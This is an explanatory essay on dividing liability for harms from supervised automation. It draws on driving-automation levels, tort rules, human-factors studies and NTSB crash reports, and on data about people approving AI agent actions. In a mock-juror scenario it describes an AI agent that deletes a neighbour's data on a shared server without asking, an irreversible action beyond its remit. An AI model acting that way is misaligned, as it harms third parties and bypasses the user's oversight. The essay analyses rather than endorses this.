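# Dividing liability between AI developers and the humans who supervise autonomous systems

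## Supervised automation and the rules that divide a loss

In supervised automation, a machine does most of a task while a person watches it. The familiar example is a car that steers itself but whose driver must still look out for trouble. Office software now works the same way when an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools and accounts, does the work and a person approves it. When such a system hurts someone, the loss must fall on the company that built it, the person who was supposed to be watching, the victim, or some combination of them. Courts mostly decide who bears the loss by applying rules much older than these systems.

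A woman driving home on a two-lane road switches on a feature that keeps her car in its lane and holds its speed. After twenty uneventful minutes, she looks down to change the destination on the navigation screen. Ahead, a courier has stopped his van half in the lane with the hazard lights off and is unloading parcels behind it. The car does not brake, she looks up too late, and the collision puts the courier in hospital. His medical bills and lost wages come to $100,000.

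The developer is the company that designed the car and its software (for a car, the manufacturer). The woman is both the user and the supervisor, the person whose job is to watch the system and step in when it errs. A deployer is an organisation that puts a system to use or offers it to others. This story has none, but if she had rented the car, the rental company would be one. With AI software, the developer and the deployer are often different companies, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how mock jurors assign fault for AI harms, expect such companies to divide liability between themselves, largely by contract.

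### Where the duty to watch the road changes

Engineers sort driving features on a scale from SAE International (2022), a standards body for the vehicle industry. Level 0 features only warn or help for a moment, Level 1 features steer or control speed, and Level 2 features do both. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on, under limited conditions at Levels 3 and 4 and everywhere at Level 5. A Level 3 system may still prompt the person to take over, but a Level 4 system will not.

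For liability, the line that matters most runs between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, or partial automation, the person in the driver's seat must "constantly supervise", and must steer or brake whenever safety requires it. In the words of SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "you are driving" whenever the features are engaged, even with your feet off the pedals. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the person must drive when the system requests it, and until then the road is the system's job. The request has to leave some time, too: under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks for help. Level 2 comes with no such promise. Its driver has to spot hazards and also spot the moment when the automation fails, a duty described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial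 Automation Mode* (2026). (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.)

Whether the woman was free to glance at the screen therefore depends on the car's level of automation. In a Level 3 car, on a road and at a speed the system was designed for (its operational design domain), she could look away, at least under SAE's scheme, and the failure to see the van was the system's. In a Level 2 car, seeing the van was her job. She may not be able to tell from the feel of the car which level it is. The Fords in the NTSB's report were only Level 2, even though they let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

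SAE assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, whatever the person actually does. In the international edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a driver who stops monitoring the road "still has the role of driver". This is sensible in a technical standard, but as a rule for dividing blame it would favor manufacturers. A company could hand the whole duty of care to the driver by selling a Level 2 feature, whether or not people can really monitor a system that almost never errs.

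At least one American court has refused to read the levels that way. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, heard in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, both sides agreed before trial that the driver had not done what a Level 2 driver must do. The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) still left the jury to decide whether the car's design was also a cause of the crash, and the jury later put part of the fault on Tesla.

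For an AI agent, the equivalent question is how much a click on "approve" affects the division of liability. One of the scenarios that Nguyen and colleagues wrote for their mock jurors raises a similar question. A restaurant owner gives an agent the password to a server he shares with a neighbour and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belonged to the neighbour's electronics shop, which loses $100,000. The jurors also read that the company behind the agent could easily have built it to ask for consent.

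Suppose the company had done so, and the restaurant owner, who has no technical skills, had clicked yes to a line about clearing old files. He would have become a supervisor in the Level 2 sense, with a formal duty to catch the mistake, but he may not have had any real chance of catching it. A supervisor who has the duty but lacks the information, time, ability or authority to carry it out is a nominal supervisor. Such a person may be blamed for the mistake and become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

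### What the injured person has to prove

The courier can bring more than one kind of claim. He would sue the driver for negligence, arguing that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that he suffered a loss. The main dispute would be over what a reasonably careful person would have done, and a Level 2 driver who was reading a screen would struggle to win it.

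He could plead negligence against the manufacturer too, but product liability law offers him another route. Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. If the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, the maker pays, however hard its engineers tried. The usual claim about driving software is design defect, a flaw that runs through the whole product line. (A manufacturing defect, by contrast, is something that went wrong in making one particular car.)

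The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out two tests for a defective design under Florida law. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that not using it made the product not reasonably safe.

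The courier might argue that people expect a car that steers itself not to drive into a parked van. He might add that a better driver monitoring system, the sensors and alerts that check whether a driver is paying attention, would have got her to look back at the road in time. The manufacturer can reply to both arguments that it need not build the safest car possible and is not liable for every accident involving its product. The risk-utility test considers reasonable alternatives, which makes it fairly close to a test of whether the engineers were careful, so "strict" is a slightly misleading word for liability in design cases.

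A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. A proper warning makes the harmful consequence clear, so a message that only tells the driver to keep her hands on the wheel is an instruction and does not satisfy the duty to warn. Makers have no duty to warn of obvious dangers. In Florida, a user's failure to read a warning usually defeats any claim about its wording, unless the maker put it where she was unlikely to see it. Bystanders can sue over an inadequate warning to someone else, so the courier can sue despite never having had a chance to read one.

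All of these claims require proof of causation, which is hard to establish against the manufacturer when the driver was distracted. The courier must show that the defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash. The manufacturer will answer that people looked at screens and phones before cars could steer themselves, and that this driver might have hit the van in any car. That argument is reasonable, and nobody can test it by repeating the drive in a different car. But under Florida law, a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability, does not have to be the only cause or even the main one, so the driver's glance and the car's design can both qualify.

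Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, most often an employer for an employee. If the woman was driving for work, her employer may take on her whole share. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case described by Nguyen and colleagues, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for owing the victim the full award. An AI agent is not a legal person, even if it may look like an employee, so nobody can sue it, and any blame that jurors feel it deserves has to go to a human or a company.

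Punitive damages come on top of compensation and are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For car makers, its courts have set the standard at "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter".

### Dividing $100,000

Suppose the jury finds the courier 10% at fault for leaving his hazard lights off, the driver 60% and the manufacturer 30%. Under comparative fault, which nearly every state uses in some form, the court first subtracts the courier's share from his damages, so he can recover at most $90,000. How much of that he collects depends on how the state's rule divides liability between the two defendants and on what the driver can pay.

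| Rule | Driver pays | Manufacturer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, driver can pay in full | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Several liability, driver has only $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Same, with the unpaid share reallocated by fault | $10,000 | $67,500 | $77,500 |
| Joint and several liability, driver has only $10,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |
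| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at 51% or more, driver has only $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. If the driver has only $10,000, the courier goes without $50,000 of the $60,000 she owes him. Under joint and several liability, he may collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant, and he will naturally go to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then seek reimbursement from the driver for what it paid beyond its own $30,000, but she still has only $10,000. The jury's percentages are the same under both rules, but joint and several liability moves the risk that the driver can't pay from the courier to the manufacturer.

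Some legal systems reallocate the missing $50,000 among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The manufacturer's share of the fault is three times the courier's, so the manufacturer pays another $37,500 and the courier bears the remaining $12,500.

Other states keep joint and several liability only for a defendant who bears most of the fault. In this example that defendant is the driver, who is the one party unable to pay, so the courier recovers nothing extra under the rule. A threshold of this kind helps the victim less as the jury assigns more of the fault to the supervisor. Florida has gone further and enters judgment by percentage of fault, "not on the basis of the doctrine of joint and several liability", as a 2006 bill published by the Florida Senate puts it.

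The victim's own fault can also defeat the claim. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing, so the courier loses the whole claim because of the hazard lights. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm survey last updated in June 2026, lists four states with this rule (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia) and the District of Columbia, which exempts pedestrians and cyclists from it. Some states apply their fault rules only to negligence claims, so a strict liability claim against the manufacturer may survive where the claim against the driver fails.

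Most states now take a middle course and deny damages to victims who bear about half the fault or more. Ten have a 50% bar, under which a victim at 50% gets nothing. Another 25 set the bar at 51%, so the same victim would still collect $50,000. Neither bar would apply to the courier, at 10% fault. Defenders of these bars say that at some point a person is responsible for their own harm. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, objected in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026) that any fixed threshold is arbitrary, and that a victim at 50.1% gets nothing while one at 49.9% may recover a great deal.

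Bars on recovery have the greatest effect when the injured person is the supervisor. If the driver was also hurt, with losses of $100,000 and the same split of fault, she could recover $30,000 from the manufacturer in California, which has no bar. In Florida she would get nothing for the same bad design, because the statute on the Florida Senate's site bars recovery by anyone more than 50% at fault for their own harm.

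More states are adopting these bars. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer record that Florida adopted one in 2023 and Louisiana in January 2026, and that New York added one in May 2026 for certain motor vehicle injury suits. Juries may soften the effect. A 2012 comparison by Best and Donohue, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault than juries in states without one, though the comparison cannot establish that the bar caused the difference.

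### Four bodies, four questions

A civil jury set those percentages. Other bodies examine the same crash, and people easily mistake their findings for a division of blame.

Accident investigators ask why a crash happened and how to prevent another. The NTSB's March 2026 report covers two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode. The board found that one driver had been distracted by the car's infotainment screen and had relied too much on the automation. It also found that Ford's driver monitoring let a brief glance at the road reset the alert timer, and it criticised the federal regulator for missing a deadline on technology to prevent impaired driving. The report makes recommendations but does not require anyone to compensate victims.

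That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), assesses whether a vehicle on the market is safe enough to stay as it is. According to the order of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, NHTSA concluded that the controls on Tesla's Autopilot did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention, and Tesla then recalled the affected cars. Such a finding can help a plaintiff, but it concerns a whole fleet and does not establish what caused any one crash.

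A civil court decides who must compensate a victim and by how much. It needs only to find that a claim is more likely true than not, and it can divide liability among the parties.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed an offence. A driver charged over a death may cite bad design to dispute what caused it or to seek a lighter sentence. But the jury can only find the driver guilty or not guilty, and cannot assign the driver a percentage of the blame.

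## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

In a crash like the courier's, whether the supervisor should have caught the error depends partly on whether anyone in her position could have.

To catch an error, a supervisor needs to know what the system is doing and what it will do next. She also needs time to understand the problem and respond, the skill to respond well, and the authority to stop the system. An employee may lack that authority in practice if every stop counts against a quota. The job must also demand no more attention than a person can sustain. If any of these is missing, she is a supervisor in name only, like the restaurant owner, who had plenty of time but lacked the information.

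Most of these conditions are matters of degree, so applying the label fairly requires evidence about what people manage to do in practice. Psychologists were collecting this evidence long before cars could steer themselves.

### The leftover jobs

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account, drawn from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers who think people are unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

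Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skills fade without use. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. When an alarm sounds, something unusual is probably happening, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She also needs a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An operator who has to step in at once must act on very little information.

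Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, and then asked the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

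Some of her remedies were modest: alarms, machines that fail in obvious ways, and regular practice at the controls or in a simulator. She saw no useful role for a person in failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argued that the response to these had to be automatic, whatever it cost, and that nobody should build the process if an automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

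A driver has more to look at than a plant operator watching a steady dial, so the half-hour figure should not be read as a limit for drivers. But two separate effects reduce a driver's attention. Vigilance declines during a single spell of watching for something rare. Automation complacency, the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that usually works, builds up with experience of a particular machine. This complacency is partly reasonable, because someone who has checked a system a thousand times and found nothing wrong has learned that checking is usually a waste of effort.

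### Drivers who are supposed to be watching

Much of the driving research measures how long people take to resume control after the car asks them to. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises this work. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that the time depends on the urgency, the time available, the form of the request and what else the driver is doing. In a 2017 experiment without any emergency, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Because the times vary so much, an average is of little use in judging whether a particular driver had long enough.

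These studies apply better to Level 3 cars than to Level 2 cars, which may give no takeover request. For Level 2, Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was following another vehicle and closing on it when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles hold their speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, that minimum came an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A driver who has taken over is therefore not yet out of danger, because braking takes time to build. The data cover only drivers who intervened, and many of the recordings came from volunteers with their own logging equipment, who may be keener than the average motorist.

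The most troubling findings concern drivers who were looking straight at the hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 people, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives the details for the 76 drivers in two of them. Each driver supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits, including objects in the lane, and that they must step in when necessary. Then the car in front swerved away to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

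In a study by Victor and colleagues, who worked at Volvo Cars, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, and drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no sooner than the rest. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues found that only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, so hindsight could have affected the ratings. Victor and colleagues concluded that automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must stay active. Manufacturers have therefore had evidence from their own industry since 2018 that instructions and reminders may not be enough.

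Drivers can be slow to react to hazards without automation too. But in the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with the automation on than when driving manually, and with less time left before a collision.

Each of these experiments covers a single encounter. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 29 people who drove a 2017 Volvo, in three groups with different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with partial automation than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and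 the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

The other trial put 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3. Over about 12,000 miles, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, because the drivers had learned when to nudge the wheel. In the seconds around each reminder, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first. The samples are small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of the system.

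The technology in both trials is now dated. Autopilot at that time checked only for force on the steering wheel, but UN Regulation No. 171 now requires newly approved systems to track the driver's eyes. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring in a Munich simulator. The system warned drivers after they looked away for five seconds, or for ten seconds in total within any thirty. Forty-five people drove the same city commute five times. On the last drive, the car headed for a construction barrier without warning, while the automation still showed as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had almost six seconds to react after the failure became visible.

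The system had worked perfectly for 22 of the drivers until it failed. Eight of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of the eight hit the barrier. On every drive, the other 23 had reached five limits where the system asked them to take over. They reacted faster when it failed. Four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one collided. The participants were mostly young men in a simulator, with a quiz and videos within reach, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary traffic. Still, the better camera did not solve the problem, and the more reliable system left its drivers less ready for the failure, much as Bainbridge had argued.

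In these experiments, 42 of 45 drivers in Munich and 55 of 76 on the test track avoided the obstacle. A prosecutor can fairly cite them as evidence that the task was possible. But a company that sells a system to a million people is in a different position from any one buyer, because it can expect a certain fraction of them to fail.

### People who approve what agents do

Evidence about the supervisors of AI agents is newer, and much of the best comes from one developer, Anthropic. Its agent Claude Code, which writes and runs software on a user's computer, originally asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

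Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether people check the commands, because most of them are harmless. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

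An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their own data. Even so, the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check had let through.

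Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. However, the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for the moment when they need to intervene.

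That may well be right, but people's reasons for interrupting agents make the interruptions weaker evidence of safety than they first appear. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who stops an agent for being slow is watching it, but may not notice if it deletes a neighbour's order data.

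The product has also changed since the February measurements. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check lets most actions proceed. When it blocks a risky one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. The check catches more dangerous commands than people do, but it still missed 11% of them in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

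Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. This suggests that people read the plans, although some of the rejections must be matters of taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan.

### When a rule requires a human

Lawmakers often respond to a risky system by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. According to Green, people cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies require. Because the policies assume that they can, an agency may adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the official overseeing it as the safeguard. This gives the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the front-line official takes the blame instead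 of the agency and the vendor.

Some evidence supports the reply that the fault lies with badly designed oversight and that better designs work. The Munich drivers who had encountered announced limits did better than those who had not. IIHS's 2024 study *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that drivers used to a system that lets them share the steering were readier to take an active role than drivers whose system switches off when they try to steer.

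Green could accept all of that. He does not object to every human check, but he wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. The disagreement is then mainly about who has to prove what, and when. A test of oversight also has to count the errors that people catch. On the Volvo test track, the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers crashed anyway.

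Another reply is to move the human's work to before the agent starts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a research-group lead whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well write them herself. If she reviews the overall pattern every so often, she may learn of a breach of confidence only after it has caused harm. They propose that she first set an agenda of rules, constraints, values, and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects what it did and why, and revises the agenda for the next round.

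The main attraction of this approach is that it requires attention when a person can give it. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the agenda is morally answerable for what follows, even without fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This does not settle who should pay damages, and it seems demanding when applied to ordinary users. A research lead can probably say which correspondence is confidential, but the restaurant owner could hardly have written a rule about shared servers, since he did not know that his neighbour's data was at risk. The user also controls only some of the failures that Baum and colleagues recognise: the principal may specify the agenda badly, the system may translate it wrongly or not comply with it, and the later inspection may miss the problem.

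### Three supervisors

A driver travelling at 70 km/h who gets two seconds' warning of a stopped car is about 39 metres away from it. If she takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, she has about 19 metres left and needs nearly 24 to stop, so she hits the car at roughly 30 km/h. She might steer around it if the next lane is clear. Otherwise she can't avoid the collision, even with the skill and authority to take control, so she is only a nominal supervisor for this hazard.

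That conclusion also depends on when the hazard became visible, not only on when the warning sounded. If the stopped car was in plain view for ten seconds, a Level 2 driver had ten seconds to respond and spent eight of them looking elsewhere or waiting for the automation to act. Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). In that case she would be at fault, although the evidence on complacency would still affect how much of the fault belongs to the company that designed the system.

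An office worker who must approve 300 agent actions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each if she never takes a break. That may be enough for a simple action, but her attention will fail first. If she did as badly as the testers late in their sessions, she would let through about 19 of every 20 dangerous actions. A trained reviewer who knows the business might do much better, but her employer should have to show that before relying on her. The employer also sets the pace. If the worker cannot slow the queue without getting into trouble with her manager, she lacks authority as well.

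The third supervisor is a user who can read a plan before the agent takes an irreversible step. He has time, he can say no, and a single decision does not wear out his attention, so his supervision depends on whether he can understand the plan. A message about clearing old files would not help the restaurant owner. But he would need no technical skill to understand one saying that the agent was about to permanently delete all order records more than a week old, most of them belonging to the electronics shop next door.

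Requests like that could also be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible, and at that rate the office worker's 300 approvals would fall to two or three. Claude itself classified the actions for this estimate, and the agent or some other check would have to recognise an irreversible step before the agent took it. Where that works, the restaurant owner who reads the plain message and still clicks yes has really supervised the deletion, and it is fair to hold him to his approval. If the agent then deletes something that was not in the plan, a court can infer very little from his click.

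## How crash investigators assign cause

Since 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated a series of crashes in which a car was steering itself while a person was supposed to be watching. In most of these cases, the board's official statement of the cause begins with that person, but the board sends most of its recommendations to companies and regulators.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

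An investigation of this kind ends with the board's members voting on findings, a statement of probable cause and recommendations. The findings record what the board considers established, including what played no part in the crash (in San Antonio, the weather and the mechanical condition of the Ford). The probable cause is usually one long sentence about why the crash happened, followed by contributing factors under a phrase such as "contributing to the crash was". The board gives none of them a percentage, so nobody can convert the statement into the percentages of fault that a jury assigns.

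The NTSB may describe a system's design as contributing to the driver's behavior or to the crash itself. In its report on a 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, it wrote that Autopilot's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance. After a very similar crash in Delray Beach in 2019, it wrote that the design had contributed to the crash. The board may also identify a problem in its findings but omit it from its statement of probable cause. In 2026 it found that Ford's driver monitoring did not effectively deal with distraction, but it did not mention driver monitoring in either of its probable-cause statements on the Ford crashes.

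Neither label is a finding of legal liability. The NTSB's regulations describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". Ford took part in the investigations of its own cars and helped extract their data. Nobody cross-examines witnesses on behalf of the victims, and the board does not ask whether anyone breached a legal duty.

Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions away from civil juries. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of an NTSB report may be used as evidence in a damages suit over a matter that the report mentions. If the board had investigated the courier's crash, neither the manufacturer's lawyer nor the courier's could read the jury the report's criticisms of the driver or the car. The board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports differently, so juries can still see the underlying measurements. *Benavides*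 raised the separate question of whether a plaintiff can use the board's recommendations to show that a company knew of a danger.

A jury that weighs the facts itself may well rank the causes differently from the board. Under Florida's rule on proximate cause, for example, a legal cause does not have to be the main one, so something the board calls a contributing factor can be enough to make a company liable.

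### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at about 75 mph, in a 70 mph zone. The driver had switched on BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Mustang nor its driver braked or steered before the impact, which killed the Honda's driver.

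The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The road was lit and straight, and he had a clear view of the Honda's position for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. Another motorist had come up behind the Honda a little earlier and changed lanes in time. The board could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably about four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

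A camera on the steering column was tracking the Ford driver's eyes. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He therefore looked at the road for one second in total. (The factual part of the NTSB's report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the six durations above come from its analysis and add up to five seconds.) The system nevertheless classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

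The reason was the alert timer, which ran for five continuous seconds of looking away but restarted if the driver looked at the road for 0.2 seconds. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) uses a stricter test for its top ratings, requiring a two-second look at the road to reset the timer. It also counts repeated glances away, with a limit of ten seconds in any thirty. The board estimated that the Ford's driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash.

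A stricter system would probably have warned the Ford driver more often, but more warnings might not have saved the Honda driver. Ford's system had already alerted him twice, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. At the second alert he was nearly 900 feet from the Honda, with a clear line of sight and enough room to stop, but he went back to looking at the screen.

The car was poorly equipped to compensate for this. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had previously registered it moving. Ford's reason was that radar can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for them endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned of other limits but did not specifically mention this one. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could in principle work at any speed,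 but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at highway speed in the dark.

The board named the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It listed two contributing factors: the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane.

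### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane. The Elantra's driver was getting out of his car, and the Prius's driver was standing in the road. Both men died.

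The Ford's driver was 23. The board estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, against Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. A laboratory also found cannabis in her blood. The car's interior camera took a single picture two seconds before impact, which shows her facing forward and holding a dark, straight-edged object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

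The monitoring system recorded that the driver's eyes were on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, and it classed her as attentive with high confidence. To find out why, investigators had a man sit in another Mach-E in the same posture and look at a phone held in the same place. The system recorded his gaze as directed at the windscreen too. The camera, mounted on the steering column, could capture his eyes but not the phone between them and the road.

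Her speed shortened the time she had to react. She would have had a clear view of the Elantra for nearly eight seconds at 45 mph, but at 71 mph she had about five. She perhaps had fewer, because investigators could not determine when a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles. Ford sold a feature that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed, but BlueCruise worked without it. Even with the feature on, a driver could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in that work zone.

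Here too the board listed the driver's failure to respond first, and attributed it to alcohol and to distraction stemming from her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It listed her speeding and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors. She was drunk and probably on her phone, and she would have been dangerous in any car. Prosecutors later charged her, as they did the operator in Tempe. Yet the board's statement names Ford, whereas its San Antonio statement refers only to what the vehicle was unable to do. This may be because Ford could easily have prevented a car that reads speed-limit signs from driving itself at 27 mph over the limit, whereas recognising a stopped car at night was a harder technical problem.

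*NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, a CNN report by Skores, quotes a Ford spokesperson as saying that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and reports that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. The statement is fair with respect to broken parts, since the board ruled out the mechanical condition of both cars as a factor. But the board also listed four deficiencies in how Ford had implemented the system. Drivers could turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, use BlueCruise without the speed-limit feature, set that feature 20 mph too high, and go hands-free in a work zone. A design can be legally defective even if nothing breaks, so Ford's statement doesn't settle whether BlueCruise's design was defective, which is the question a civil court would care about most.

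### Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car had an automated driving system that was still under development. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the system and take over when necessary.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to documents from the investigation, Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would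 have taken harder braking than its specifications allowed. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking would only reduce the force of the impact. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

This left the operator as the last safeguard, but she was looking at her phone, which she had placed near the bottom of the centre console. FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* reports that she was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

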